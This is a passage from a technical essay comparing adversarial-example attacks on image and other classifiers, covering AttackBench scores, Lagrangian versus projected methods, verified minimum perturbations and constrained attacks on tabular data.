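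Suppose the attack on the two-pixel classifier has reached the boundary at (0.95, 0), and each step can have an L2 length of at most 0.1. The first step moves to about (0.883, 0.074), lowering the large coordinate and raising the small one just enough to stay on the boundary. The optimum, (0.5, 0.5), is 0.673 from the starting point, so the attack reaches it on the seventh step. The best step from there is zero, so the attack stops. It avoids the zigzag of direct descent because each step accounts for both coordinates and the boundary together.

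### Is the simpler attack better?

In *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”*, Carlini (2022) prefers PGD to his own 2016 attack, which he calls too complicated. The attack used Adam, 10,000 iterations, twenty rounds of binary search and the tanh substitution. He recalls that each component improved results by something like 5%, but together they made the attack very slow and, more importantly in his view, hard to understand. Plain gradient descent works well enough without them. He writes that PGD is "simpler, and as a result, better", and that it deserved to win on technical grounds alone.

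Simplicity matters to him because attacking a defended network is much harder than attacking an undefended one. The attacker usually has to adapt the method to the defence, and someone who has used all their ingenuity on the basic attack has none left to adapt it. The 2016 results support him even more strongly on the tanh substitution, which did no better than clipping after each step with the loss he and Wagner chose.

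However, PGD is simple partly because it solves an easier problem. It takes the maximum perturbation size ε as given, whereas the twenty rounds of binary search were used to find a penalty weight c that would give a small perturbation. Finding the smallest perturbation with PGD also requires an outer search, although bisection on ε is easier to understand than a search over c and usually needs fewer rounds.

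Projection also needs an allowed set with a simple shape. Liang and colleagues note that simple projection formulas exist for the L-infinity and L1 norms combined with the pixel limits. For the L2 norm, projecting onto the pixel limits and then onto the ball gives an allowed image, though not always the nearest one. For most other distances there is no formula, and existing PGD methods don't apply.

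The choice of ε can also hide differences between networks. Two networks can both have 50% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 even if the first fails on its remaining images at 1/255 and the second only at 7/255. Liang and colleagues say that robust accuracy at a preset ε is often a bad measure of robustness for this kind of reason. A fixed ε makes more sense in adversarial training, where the trainer has already decided which perturbations the network should resist.

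## Which attacks find smaller perturbations, and at what cost?

Papers that introduce an attack usually report that it beats earlier ones, but the networks tested and the number of iterations allowed differ from paper to paper. In 2021, Matyasko and Chau claimed that PDPGD outperformed the best existing L-infinity attacks, and Pintor and colleagues made a similar claim for FMN. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to compare attacks under equal conditions. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks, 33 of them for the L-infinity norm.

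### The AttackBench conditions

The CIFAR-10 tests used the whole test set and five networks:

- an undefended network;
- a network with a certified defence, which makes it possible to prove some robustness;
- a network with confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which aims to resist attacks it did not meet in training;
- a network that obfuscates its gradients, so that following them is a poor guide for an attack;
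- a network that combines adversarial training with data augmentation.

The ImageNet tests used 5,000 images, one undefended network and three with adversarial training. All the attacks were untargeted.

Each attack can use at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. Forward and backward passes each count as one, so an ordinary gradient attack gets 1,000 steps. Once an attack reaches the limit, the benchmark returns the correct class and a zero gradient, which stops the attack's progress without crashing the code. The benchmark also records the smallest successful perturbation from the whole run, because some implementations return their last result instead of their best.

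Fixed-budget attacks such as PGD need an outer search to find a minimum perturbation. Cinà and colleagues start the search at ε = 1/255, double ε after each failure or halve it after each success until they have upper and lower limits, and then bisect. They run the attack ten times per search, which leaves about 100 gradient steps for each run.

Ten runs are enough to estimate the smallest norm precisely. Suppose it is 7.65/255, or 0.03. The attack fails at budgets of 1, 2 and 4 brightness levels and succeeds at 8. The six remaining runs narrow the interval from four levels to 0.0625 of a level, which is less than 1% of the norm. However, each run has only 100 steps, so it can miss a perturbation that exists within its budget, and the search then moves to budgets that are too large.

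### What the optimality score measures

Let R_a(ε) be the robust accuracy under attack a with budget ε. A better attack makes this curve fall sooner, so the area under it is smaller:

A_a = ∫ R_a(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε = ε₀.

Cinà and colleagues compare this with the area for an imaginary best attack, A_best, which takes the smallest perturbation that any implementation found for each image. The upper end of the integral, ε₀, is the budget at which this best attack fools the network on every image. If ρ is the accuracy on unaltered images, the optimality score is

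(ρε₀ − A_a) / (ρε₀ − A_best).

An attack scores 100% if it matches the best result on every image, and 0% if it finds no adversarial perturbation within ε₀. The global score averages these scores over the networks.

The formula is easier to interpret image by image. Write d_i for the norm that the attack finds on image i and d_i* for the best norm that any attack finds. Integrating the curve gives

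score = Σ_i (ε₀ − d_i)⁺ / Σ_i (ε₀ − d_i*),

where the sums cover the images that the network classifies correctly before the attack.

The score therefore depends on how far the typical image's best norm lies below the hardest image's. It can rank attacks but does not convert directly into perturbation size, so a score of 97% does not mean that the perturbations are within 3% of the best. For example, suppose two images have best norms of 0.03 and 0.15, so that ε₀ is 0.15. An attack that finds norms 10% larger, 0.033 and 0.165, scores 0.117/0.12 = 97.5%. If the best norms are 0.12 and 0.15 instead, an attack that finds norms 10% larger scores 60%.

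The best attack is only the best of those in the benchmark. If every implementation fails to find the same small perturbation, all their scores are too high.

### Results for the L-infinity norm

Targeted Auto-PGD had the highest global score on both datasets. It runs Auto-PGD towards several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result. On CIFAR-10 it scored 97.6%, just ahead of ordinary Auto-PGD at 97.5%. BIM, the iterative gradient sign method that Carlini and Wagner used as a baseline, came third with 94.6%.

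The table gives the CIFAR-10 scores for each network. AdvLib is an attack library, and ART is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox.

| Attack | Undefended | Certified | Confidence-calibrated | Obfuscated gradients | Adversarial training, augmented data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Auto-PGD | 99.5 | 97.6 | 96.2 | 94.7 | 99.8 | 97.6 |
| PGD (AdvLib) | 96.9 | 94.2 | 97.3 | 81.9 | 95.9 | 93.2 |
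| PDPGD | 96.4 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 94.9 | 90.8 |
| FMN | 97.0 | 80.0 | 95.1 | 81.1 | 98.7 | 90.4 |
| FAB (AdvLib) | 97.7 | 96.6 | 98.4 | 0.6 | 98.4 | 78.3 |
| Carlini–Wagner (AdvLib) | 61.0 | 77.0 | 0.6 | 81.4 | 94.9 | 63.0 |
| Carlini–Wagner (ART) | 42.3 | 69.2 | 61.7 | 57.9 | 81.1 | 62.5 |

The ranking of the attacks depends on which networks are included. FAB's average is low because of one network, the one with obfuscated gradients, which it fooled on 99.9% of images but only with very large perturbations. FAB relies on a linear approximation of the decision boundary, and misleading gradients make that approximation useless. On the other four networks, FAB averages 97.8%, close to targeted Auto-PGD's 98.3% and well above PDPGD's 91.9%.

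The leading attacks on ImageNet scored similarly, with targeted Auto-PGD at 99.2%, PDPGD at 98.2%, and FMN and BIM at about 98%. PDPGD's result shows that a Lagrangian attack with a proximal step can perform almost as well as one that uses projection.

The middle of the ranking also changes easily. In a separate CIFAR-10 comparison that processed one image at a time, PDPGD rose to 94.6% and overtook PGD, at 93.6%.

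### Is the Carlini–Wagner score fair?

The Carlini–Wagner attack scores low partly because of the benchmark's limit of 2,000 passes. Most implementations use 10,000 steps by default and repeat the run for several values of c, so Cinà and colleagues reduced the settings to fit the whole search within the limit.

A limit of 1,000 steps in total is a severe cut for the L-infinity version. On a typical CIFAR-10 image, the schedule in the original paper lowers the threshold about 41 times, so each threshold gets about 24 steps, even if the first value of c works every time. PDPGD and FMN adjust the penalty weight or the bound after every step, so they still get one complete run within the same limit.

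The two implementations score poorly on different networks, so the limit does not fully explain their results. AdvLib's version scored 94.9% on the network with adversarial training and augmented data, the same as PDPGD. On the confidence-calibrated network, AdvLib's version scored 0.6% and ART's scored 61.7%. AdvLib's version fooled that network on every image, but it stopped early, after 613 of its 2,000 passes, with perturbations that were far too large.

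Cinà and colleagues class the ART toolbox's Carlini–Wagner L-infinity attack as minimum-norm, but in 2018 it kept the perturbation within a preset budget and had no norm term. If the benchmark ran code of the 2018 design, the score is for an attack that was not designed to find the smallest perturbation.

Scores around 60% are also hard to interpret. The version of Auto-PGD in TorchAttacks, another library, made one forward pass per image and no backward pass, so it cannot have attacked anything. Its recorded successes are presumably images that the network already misclassified. The formula should give it a score of about zero, but its five published scores average 61.3%, almost the same as the Carlini–Wagner attack. Whatever the cause, the lower part of the ranking does not reliably separate weak attacks from attacks that did not run.

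#### Running time

The Carlini–Wagner attack also looks very slow in the benchmark, with a time of 2,314 seconds. This is the ART version's time on its slowest network, the one with adversarial training and augmented data. AdvLib's version took 265 seconds on the same network with a similar number of passes, 1,822 compared with 1,979. Most of the ninefold difference must therefore come from the code around the network. (The times probably cover one batch of 128 images, since 1,000 steps on all 10,000 would take the benchmark's graphics card far longer.)

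Differences in code also affect the run times of the fastest attacks. The original implementation of targeted Auto-PGD took up to 626 seconds, AdvLib's up to 223, and PDPGD up to 285. AdvLib's search over ε is much more efficient because, unlike the other libraries, it can give each image in a batch its own ε. With one image at a time, the gap closed, with targeted Auto-PGD taking 8.8 seconds per image, ordinary Auto-PGD 10.0 and PDPGD 12.4.

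#### One attack, several scores

Implementations of Auto-PGD differ from each other by more than most attacks do. On CIFAR-10, ART's version scored 77.5%, 20 points below the original. Cinà and colleagues traced a larger gap under the L1 norm to one setting, the number of random starting points per run. ART's default is five and the original's is one, so ART uses up its passes before it reaches small budgets.

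On ImageNet, the original code scored 39.1%, compared with 97.0% for AdvLib's version. Cinà and colleagues note that the original uses cross-entropy by default, while AdvLib uses a scaled difference of logits.

The loss is unlikely to explain the whole 58-point gap. On CIFAR-10, the original scored slightly higher than AdvLib's version, 97.5% to 96.2%. Liang and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD with both kinds of loss on ImageNet-100, and robust accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. They used a different network and a fixed budget, so the two results do not strictly conflict, but most of the gap remains unexplained.

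### The effect of tuning

AttackBench uses default settings, which favours attacks that need little tuning. To measure how much this matters, Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with FAB and the Brendel–Bethge attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and three robust networks, allowing each attack about 1,000 forward passes per run.

One comparison keeps the best result from 10 to 16 runs of every attack per image, with different settings or starting points. The other uses one group of settings for all images. The table gives the median L-infinity norms on the three networks in order.

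| Attack | Best settings for each image | Same settings for all images | Time per forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAB | 0.033, 0.043, 0.025 | 0.038, 0.052, 0.029 | 85–110 ms |
| Brendel–Bethge | 0.032, 0.041, 0.024 | 0.044, 0.054, 0.029 | 61–63 ms |
| FMN | 0.032, 0.040, 0.024 | 0.034, 0.042, 0.024 | 25–30 ms |

With individual tuning, the three attacks found perturbations whose sizes were within 8% of each other on every network. With shared settings, the Brendel–Bethge median on the first network was 29% above FMN's. Much of FMN's advantage is therefore that one configuration works on most images, so the attacker avoids many repeated runs. FMN also takes less time per pass because it clips the perturbation, whereas the other two attacks solve a small optimisation problem at each step.

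The same effect may explain why PDPGD does worse in AttackBench than in its own paper. Cinà and colleagues ran it with default settings, whereas Matyasko and Chau tuned its step size and allowed it up to 50,500 iterations. Both results can be correct for the amount of computation each involved.

Running most of these attacks for longer from a single starting point would probably improve their results only slightly. On the CIFAR-10 networks, FMN came within 10% of its final norm after 14 to 22 passes, Brendel–Bethge after 20 to 24 and FAB after 50 to 54.

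Pintor and colleagues also compared FMN with PGD on ImageNet, with perturbations limited to ε = 0.0004, about a tenth of a brightness level. Against a ResNet-18, FMN succeeded on 55.2% of images and PGD on 51.0%. Against VGG-16, both succeeded on 49.0%. The attacks were tuned on only 20 images, so the four-point gap on ResNet-18 could depend on the settings.

### PyGRANSO against projection

AttackBench does not include PyGRANSO, the constrained solver that handles the shared bound. Liang and colleagues compared it with Auto-PGD in the fixed-budget setting. They attacked a large CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained against L-infinity attacks, and an ImageNet-100 network trained against perceptual attacks, which limit a measure of visual difference instead of a norm.

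The table gives robust accuracy as a percentage, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. In the combined columns, an image counts as fooled if the attack succeeded with either loss.

| | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.03 | ImageNet-100, ε = 0.016 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.81 | 75.04 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 69.44 | 46.78 |
| Auto-PGD, logit difference | 67.71 | 47.54 |
| Auto-PGD, combined | 67.33 | 45.20 |
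| PyGRANSO, cross-entropy | 88.71 | 73.92 |
| PyGRANSO, logit difference | 68.20 | 47.72 |
| PyGRANSO, combined | 68.17 | 47.72 |
| Both attacks, both losses | 67.26 | 45.12 |

With the logit difference as the loss, PyGRANSO came within half a percentage point of Auto-PGD on both datasets. Combining the logit difference with cross-entropy improved Auto-PGD by 2.3 points on ImageNet-100 but did not help PyGRANSO, whose cross-entropy runs rarely succeeded.

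Liang and colleagues argue that a reliable evaluation needs several solvers, because each finds some perturbations that the others miss. The L-infinity results only slightly support this. Adding PyGRANSO to Auto-PGD lowered robust accuracy by 0.07 percentage points on CIFAR-10 (seven of 10,000 test images) and 0.08 on ImageNet-100 (four of 5,000). Running Auto-PGD with a second loss lowered it much more, by 0.38 and 1.58 points compared with the better single loss.

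PyGRANSO also took about ten times as long as Auto-PGD, which had five random starts of 100 iterations each. Liang and colleagues accept that this makes it a poor choice for adversarial training, which requires attacking every batch of images. They recommend it for evaluation because it can check whether a result is close to a local optimum and meets the constraints.

#### Why did cross-entropy fail?

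With cross-entropy, PyGRANSO lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by only 2.1 points. Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, reached 71.6%, so the network was clearly easy to fool at this budget and the drop was small because the solver failed.

Liang and colleagues think the cause is probably scaling. Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. Its slope with respect to p is −1/p, which grows in size from about 1.1 at p = 0.9 to 10 at p = 0.1. The objective's gradient therefore grows as the attack progresses, while the constraint violation keeps the same scale or shrinks. PyGRANSO has to balance the two, and a large objective gradient makes it give too little weight to the constraints. The logit difference always has a slope of 1. Auto-PGD avoids the problem because its sign step discards the size of the gradient and clipping enforces the budget at every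 iteration.

They had already capped the cross-entropy loss at ln 10, or about 2.3, to limit this effect. With ten classes, the network must be wrong once the correct class's probability p falls below 0.1, which is where the loss passes ln 10. The cap removes the steepest part of the curve, but evidently not enough of it.

The scaling of the loss cannot fully explain the failure. On ImageNet-100, PyGRANSO attacked the same network with the same loss under an L2 budget of 4.7 and lowered its accuracy to 42.50%, slightly lower than the 43.52% it reached with the logit difference. The failure appears when the L-infinity budget replaces the L2 budget. One difference is that the L-infinity version combines thousands of coordinate limits into one constraint, while the L2 budget is a single constraint that is smooth except at zero. Because ε also changed, the experiment does not isolate the effect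 of this difference.

#### Minimum-norm results

For the minimum-norm problem, Liang and colleagues compared PyGRANSO with FAB. The CIFAR-10 figures cover 88 images.

| | FAB mean | FAB median | PyGRANSO mean | PyGRANSO median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0298 | 0.0245 | 0.0298 | 0.0252 |
| ImageNet-100 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

The two attacks are practically equal on average. For CIFAR-10, the paper reports identical means but also a mean difference of 0.0008 in FAB's favour, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Even a difference of 0.0008 would be too small to distinguish from chance with 88 images, because the per-image differences had a standard deviation of 0.007.

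That variation is about a quarter of the typical norm. On some images one attack must have found a much smaller perturbation than the other, even though the averages agree. An evaluator who has the resources to run both attacks should do so and keep the smaller perturbation for each image.

The shared bound gave PyGRANSO no advantage over FAB for L-infinity perturbations, although PyGRANSO's L1 version found perturbations 14% smaller than FAB's on CIFAR-10. FAB already solves the L-infinity subproblem exactly by sorting, so a general solver can improve little on it. PyGRANSO ran slower than FAB on CIFAR-10 but faster on ImageNet-100, where FAB needs gradients for 100 classes.

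### How far above the true minimum?

All these comparisons are between attacks. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) compares the perturbations found by the Carlini–Wagner attack with the smallest that exist. It uses Reluplex, a verifier for ReLU networks that extends the simplex method for linear programming. Given an image and a distance, Reluplex either finds an adversarial example within that distance or proves that none exists.

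Bisection between zero and the norm of the Carlini–Wagner perturbation locates the minimum to within 0.001. If the search fails at a given bound, that proves no adversarial perturbation exists within it, which a failed PGD search would not prove, so the lower limit is as trustworthy as the upper.

At the time, exact verification could handle only networks with a few hundred hidden units. Carlini and colleagues therefore trained a small MNIST network with three layers of 24 units, which classified 97% of images correctly. They trained a second copy with the adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues. They targeted all nine wrong classes for each of ten images, making 90 attacks on each network.

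Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 L-infinity cases on the ordinary network and 81 on the adversarially trained one. When it ran out of time, Carlini and colleagues used the smallest perturbation found so far.

| Network and cases | Carlini–Wagner norm | Smallest norm found | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 38 solved | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, all 90 | 0.063 | 0.061 | 6.0% |
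| Adversarially trained, 81 solved | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, all 90 | 0.219 | 0.203 | 10.6% |

Only the rows for solved cases compare the attack with a proven minimum. In the other cases, the unfinished search may have stopped well above the minimum, so the smaller reduction over all 90 cases does not mean that the attack did better on them. On the ordinary network, the Carlini–Wagner norms averaged 0.042 for the solved cases, while the averages in the table imply about 0.078 for the other 52. The 11.6% gap may not hold for those harder cases.

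In many cases the error was also well above the 11.6% average, with the proven minimum 30% or 40% below the attack's result. For the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the gaps ranged from 21% to 47%. If the attack did badly for one target class, it often did badly for other targets on the same image.

Carlini and colleagues found that in the worst cases, gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and ended in a poor local minimum. It found the true solution after a small initial step towards it. Random steps did not help much. In 784 dimensions, a random step rarely points in a useful direction, whereas in the earlier example with two hidden units, 39% of random starting points led to the smaller perturbation.

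If the attack used the 0.9 threshold schedule, the schedule could account for part of the gap, because the last threshold met can be up to 11% above the true minimum. If the minimum is equally likely to lie anywhere between two thresholds, it is about 5% below the last threshold met on average. Gaps of 30% or more need another cause, such as local minima.

The Carlini–Wagner attack was much better at estimating the ratio between the two networks' minimum perturbations than at estimating the minimum for either network. In the 35 cases that Reluplex solved on both networks, the average proven minimum rose from 0.039 to 0.165 with adversarial training, a factor of 4.2. The average Carlini–Wagner norm rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. The attack overestimated the minimum by a similar proportion on both networks, so the errors nearly cancelled in the ratio. In 7 of the 35 cases, however,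 the proven minimum became smaller with adversarial training, by 12.8% on average.

This experiment covers one attack and two tiny networks, so it cannot rank PDPGD, FMN and Auto-PGD by their distance from the true minimum. Mixed-integer programming, the other exact approach, is also limited to small networks. On larger networks, AttackBench's best attack is the nearest substitute for the true minimum, but gradient attacks could all start in the same wrong direction.

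### What explains the ranking?

Whether an attack uses a penalty or a projection explains little of the difference in scores by itself. PDPGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack both penalise the perturbation's size, yet their CIFAR-10 scores are 28 points apart. Targeted Auto-PGD uses a projection instead, and its ImageNet score is one point from PDPGD's. How an attack handles the penalty weight seems to matter more than whether it uses a penalty.

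Cinà and colleagues emphasise normalised gradients. Nearly all the high-ranking attacks take the sign of the gradient or rescale it, so the step length does not depend on the scale of the network's output. This probably helps when one default setting has to work on five very different networks. But normalisation is not enough on its own, since the fast gradient sign method also uses the sign and scored only 62.9%. Nor does normalisation easily explain the Carlini–Wagner result, because Adam, the optimiser in the original attack, also rescales the gradient.

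They also note that none of the first-placed attacks uses a fixed step size. The L-infinity scores suggest that varying the step size has a modest benefit. Auto-PGD, which shortens its steps, scored 97.5%, while BIM and PGD scored 94.6% and 93.2%. Auto-PGD also adds momentum, so the step-size schedule may account for only part of the three- or four-point difference. PDPGD and FMN also shorten their steps, but both scored below ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10.

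The most likely reasons for the gap between the Carlini–Wagner attack and the others are the limit of 2,000 passes and faults in particular implementations. The Carlini–Wagner attack divides a fixed number of steps among many values of τ and c. Auto-PGD also divides its steps, but into only ten runs, and each run can make good use of 100 steps. The evidence that the limit matters is indirect, because AttackBench used only one. Running the same Carlini–Wagner code with 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 passes would show how much of the gap comes from the limit.

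## What can Lagrangian attacks do that projection cannot?

On the ordinary L-infinity problem, the best Lagrangian attacks come close to the best projected ones but do not beat them. Liang and colleagues argue for their constrained solver, PyGRANSO, because it accepts distance metrics that have no simple projection, reports how good its solution is, gives a distance for each image, and finds perturbations that differ from those of PGD.

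### Constraints without a simple projection

PGD must project back onto the allowed set after every step. Clipping does this for the L-infinity norm and the pixel limits, but projection is harder when the features of an input depend on each other. In a loan application, for example, an attacker who changes the debt must also change the debt-to-income ratio, or a simple check will expose the attack.

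In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) attack classifiers whose input data must obey certain rules. They write each rule as an inequality g_j(x + δ) ≤ b_j, where g_j can be any differentiable function, and look for the smallest L2 perturbation δ that fools the classifier and satisfies every inequality.

Write v_j = g_j(x + δ) − b_j for the amount by which the input breaks rule j, which is negative if it obeys the rule. A slack variable φ_j ≥ 0 turns the inequality into the equation v_j + φ_j = 0. In the Carlini–Wagner penalty, slack measures how far a coordinate exceeds its limit, but here it measures the unused room below the limit. The augmented Lagrangian adds

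λ_j(v_j + φ_j) + (ρ_j/2)(v_j + φ_j)²

for each rule, where λ_j is the multiplier and ρ_j the penalty strength. As a function of φ_j this is a parabola, and its lowest point with φ_j ≥ 0 is

φ_j = max(0, −λ_j/ρ_j − v_j).

Adding v_j to both sides gives v_j + φ_j = max(v_j, −λ_j/ρ_j), which eliminates the slack from the problem. This leaves the classical augmented Lagrangian penalty, with one multiplier for each rule. Nishad and colleagues treat the requirement to fool the classifier in the same way.

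After each gradient step on δ, the attack adds ρ_j·max(v_j, −λ_j/ρ_j) to the multiplier λ_j. Suppose λ_j is 0.15 and ρ_j is 1. If the input violates the constraint by 0.1 (v_j = 0.1), the multiplier rises to 0.25. If the input satisfies it with 0.05 to spare (v_j = −0.05), the multiplier falls to 0.10. With 0.3 to spare, the multiplier falls only to zero, because the max term keeps it from becoming negative.

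The tests used loan applications, network traffic, traffic from medical devices, and sensor readings from two water systems, with 45 to 123 features per input. The table gives the percentage of inputs on which each attack fooled the classifier without breaking a rule, with a perturbation of L2 norm at most 0.4 and 300 iterations. CAPx is the new attack, MoEvA2 is an evolutionary search that also uses the rules, and PGD does not use them.

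| Data | CAPx | MoEvA2 | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 45.2 | 19.4 | 0.0 |
| Network traffic | 83.8 | 63.4 | 2.2 |
| Medical devices | 97.8 | 95.2 | 12.6 |
| Water treatment | 91.2 | 89.0 | 32.8 |
| Water distribution | 25.6 | 3.8 | 1.0 |

Nishad and colleagues also ran both attacks for 625 iterations, with a population ten times larger for MoEvA2. MoEvA2 then overtook CAPx on loans, 69.4% to 56.6%, and was about level elsewhere, but each MoEvA2 iteration took between 6 and 108 times as long.

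The PGD column shows that an attacker can't ignore the rules, but not that projection would fail. For the two water systems, the only rule was a linear inequality. Nishad and colleagues found in the data a combination of sensor readings that stays close to zero in normal operation, and required it to stay small under attack. Projecting onto a single linear inequality takes one line of algebra, so PGD with that projection is the obvious missing baseline.

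A related experiment, which looked for one perturbation that works on many inputs, did include a method with a projection step for linear rules, called ConAML. It succeeded on 10.7% of unseen water-treatment inputs, compared with 49.6% for the Lagrangian attack. But ConAML also builds its perturbation one input at a time, which Nishad and colleagues say makes it oscillate, so its lower success rate may not be due to the projection.

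None of these experiments minimised the L-infinity norm. The formulation extends to other norms, but putting the L-infinity norm in the objective would bring back its sparse subgradients. Adding the constraints |δ_i| ≤ t and minimising t should avoid that.

The lack of a simple formula also doesn't rule out projection. *Frame the adversary* (2026) projects onto an ellipsoid, the set of perturbations with δᵀMδ ≤ ε² for a positive definite matrix M. The nearest allowed point to a perturbation outside the set is

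δ′ = (I + 2λM)⁻¹δ,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is the Lagrange multiplier that puts δ′ exactly on the surface. The attacker only has to search for one number, λ. Here a Lagrangian method computes the projection itself.

Another option is an approximate projection. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) alternates PGD steps with steps of a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic data. During the diffusion steps, gradient descent reduces the constraint violation.

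### Perceptual distances

The evidence for Lagrangian methods is stronger when the distance involves a neural network, as LPIPS does. Liang and colleagues attacked the 5,000 validation images of ImageNet-100 with a maximum LPIPS distance of 0.5. They compared PyGRANSO with PPGD, which projects onto a linear approximation of the distance, and with two penalty attacks, LPA and Fast-LPA. The table shows the percentage of images on which each attack succeeded within the limit and the percentage on which it exceeded the limit.

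| Attack | Success, cross-entropy | Over the limit, cross-entropy | Success, logit difference | Over the limit, logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPGD | 25.5 | 5.44 | 38.5 | 0 |
| LPA | 80.5 | 0 | 97.0 | 0 |
| Fast-LPA | 3.54 | 73.8 | 56.8 | 41.6 |
| PyGRANSO | 93.6 | 0.62 | 100 | 0 |

A perfect attack should score about 100%, because PyGRANSO found successful perturbations at distances well below 0.5 for all 85 images in a sample. PPGD therefore failed on a fairly easy problem, although another approximate projection might do better. LPA scored 97%, so an ordinary penalty method can come close to the general solver. Fast-LPA's results show what happens when a penalty method fails to enforce its limit.

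### Checking the solution

PyGRANSO stops when the constraint violation and an estimate of the distance from stationarity both fall below their tolerances. At a stationary point, no small allowed step improves the objective, to a first approximation. If the solver reaches its iteration limit first, the user can use both values to decide whether to continue. Auto-PGD and FAB instead stop after a preset number of iterations, 100 per run by default.

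In Liang and colleagues' longer runs, both FAB and Auto-PGD often found their best result well after the default iteration limit, and the best stopping point varied from image to image. Unlike Auto-PGD, FAB has no step-size schedule that lengthens with the limit, so its late improvements are better evidence that 100 iterations can be too few.

The size of those improvements is less clear, because Liang and colleagues show when the best result came but not how much better it was. Pintor and colleagues' tests suggest that FAB makes most of its progress much earlier.

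A PGD user learns little from the constraint violation, since clipping keeps every perturbation within the budget. Stationarity is more useful, but a PGD user can check it too, with one more backward pass. For a fixed L-infinity budget, ignoring pixel limits, a perturbation is stationary if every coordinate either has a zero gradient or is at its limit on the side that lowers the attack loss. PyGRANSO's test, which combines recent gradients, is more reliable near a kink.

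A perturbation can pass the test without being the smallest. In the earlier network with two hidden units, (0.5, 0.5) passes, although the smallest perturbation is (−0.4, −0.4). A perturbation can also pass because the loss is flat. If a saturated softmax makes the gradient round to zero, a fixed-budget attack is already stationary at the original image.

An experiment by Liang and colleagues shows how far a solver's answer can be from the minimum. They found minimum distances for 60 CIFAR-10 images in the L1.5 and L8 norms, then ran fixed-budget attacks at 0.8 and 1.2 times each distance. If every solution were exact, robust accuracy would be 100% at the smaller budget and 0% at the larger.

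| Norm | 0.8 times the distance | 1.2 times the distance |
|---|---|---|
| L1.5 | 98.33% | 13% |
| L8 | 93.33% | 1% |

For L8, 93.33% means that on four images the solver found a perturbation at least 20% smaller than its supposed minimum. For L1.5, it failed on 13% of images at a budget where it had already found a successful perturbation. Liang and colleagues rightly regard this as reasonable quality, but the errors show why an evaluator should run a second attack even when the first has converged.

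### A distance for each input

A list of minimum distances gives the robust accuracy at every ε and identifies the most fragile images. The distances can vary a lot. In Liang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, FAB's L-infinity distances had a mean of 0.030 and a standard deviation of 0.022.

The ranking of two networks at a single budget ε can also reverse at other budgets. In *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021) write that a network more resistant than another at one budget is also more resistant at others. Their CIFAR-10 figures contain an exception, in the comparison of their training method with MSD, which trains against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together.

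| L-infinity budget | Their method | MSD |
|---|---|---|
| 6/255 | 57.81% | 57.13% |
| 8/255 | 48.12% | 48.69% |
| 10/255 | 38.84% | 39.97% |

The differences are small, but the order changes between 6/255 and 8/255. A preset budget can also be too large to show which images are harder to attack. The LPIPS limit of 0.5 was larger than every distance PyGRANSO found, so a perfect attack would reduce robust accuracy to zero.

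These are good reasons to measure minimum distances, but they don't favour a Lagrangian attack, because FMN, FAB and bisection with PGD also find a distance for each image. A Lagrangian attack has an advantage only for distance functions that these methods can't handle.

### Do the solvers find different perturbations?

Liang and colleagues measure how widely a perturbation spreads with the ratio ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂. The ratio is 1 if only one coordinate changes and √n if all n coordinates change equally. In the two-pixel example, the ratio is 1 for (0.95, 0), 1.389 for (0.59, 0.4) and 1.414 for (0.5, 0.5).

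They computed the ratio for 500 ImageNet-100 images. The norm had a large effect, with L1 producing sparse perturbations and L-infinity dense ones. For a given norm, PyGRANSO's ratios varied more than Auto-PGD's or FAB's. Switching between cross-entropy and the logit difference also changed PyGRANSO's perturbations more than Auto-PGD's.

This variety is possible because a large budget allows many solutions. With ε = 0.6, both (0.5, 0.5) and (0.59, 0.4) fool the two-pixel classifier. PyGRANSO's capped loss is the same for all clear successes, so the solver can stop at any of them. PGD's sign steps, by contrast, keep pushing coordinates towards their limits.

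Liang and colleagues see this variety as another reason to combine solvers. But an attack needs only one successful perturbation per image, so variety helps only if the solvers fail on different images. They rarely did for the L-infinity norm, since adding PyGRANSO to Auto-PGD lowered robust accuracy by less than 0.1 points on both datasets. For L2, it lowered robust accuracy by 0.15 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.40 on ImageNet-100.

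The 2022 workshop paper by Liang and colleagues seemed to show a larger benefit from combining the solvers, but most of it probably came from adding a second loss. The combination gave an L-infinity robust accuracy of 45.2% on ImageNet-100, compared with 48.0% for the best single attack, but it pooled two losses as well as two solvers. In the 2023 results, Auto-PGD reached 45.20% by itself when it used both losses.

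### The L-infinity norm in speech recognition

The difficulty with the L-infinity norm returned when Carlini and Wagner attacked speech recognition in 2018. The input is a waveform, a long list of sound samples, and the attacker wants the network to transcribe a chosen sentence. They measured distortion in decibels. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019), which uses the same measure, explains that it follows the L-infinity convention for images. With absolute values written in, the loudness of a perturbation is

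dB(δ) = max_i 20 log₁₀|δ_i|,

and its relative loudness is dB(δ) − dB(x). A perturbation whose largest sample is 1% of the recording's largest sample has a relative loudness of −40 dB. Since the logarithm always increases, the quietest perturbation by this measure is also the one with the smallest L-infinity norm.

To avoid the oscillation, Carlini and Wagner capped the largest sample and penalised the squared L2 norm:

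minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·ℓ(x + δ)  subject to  dB(δ) − dB(x) ≤ τ.

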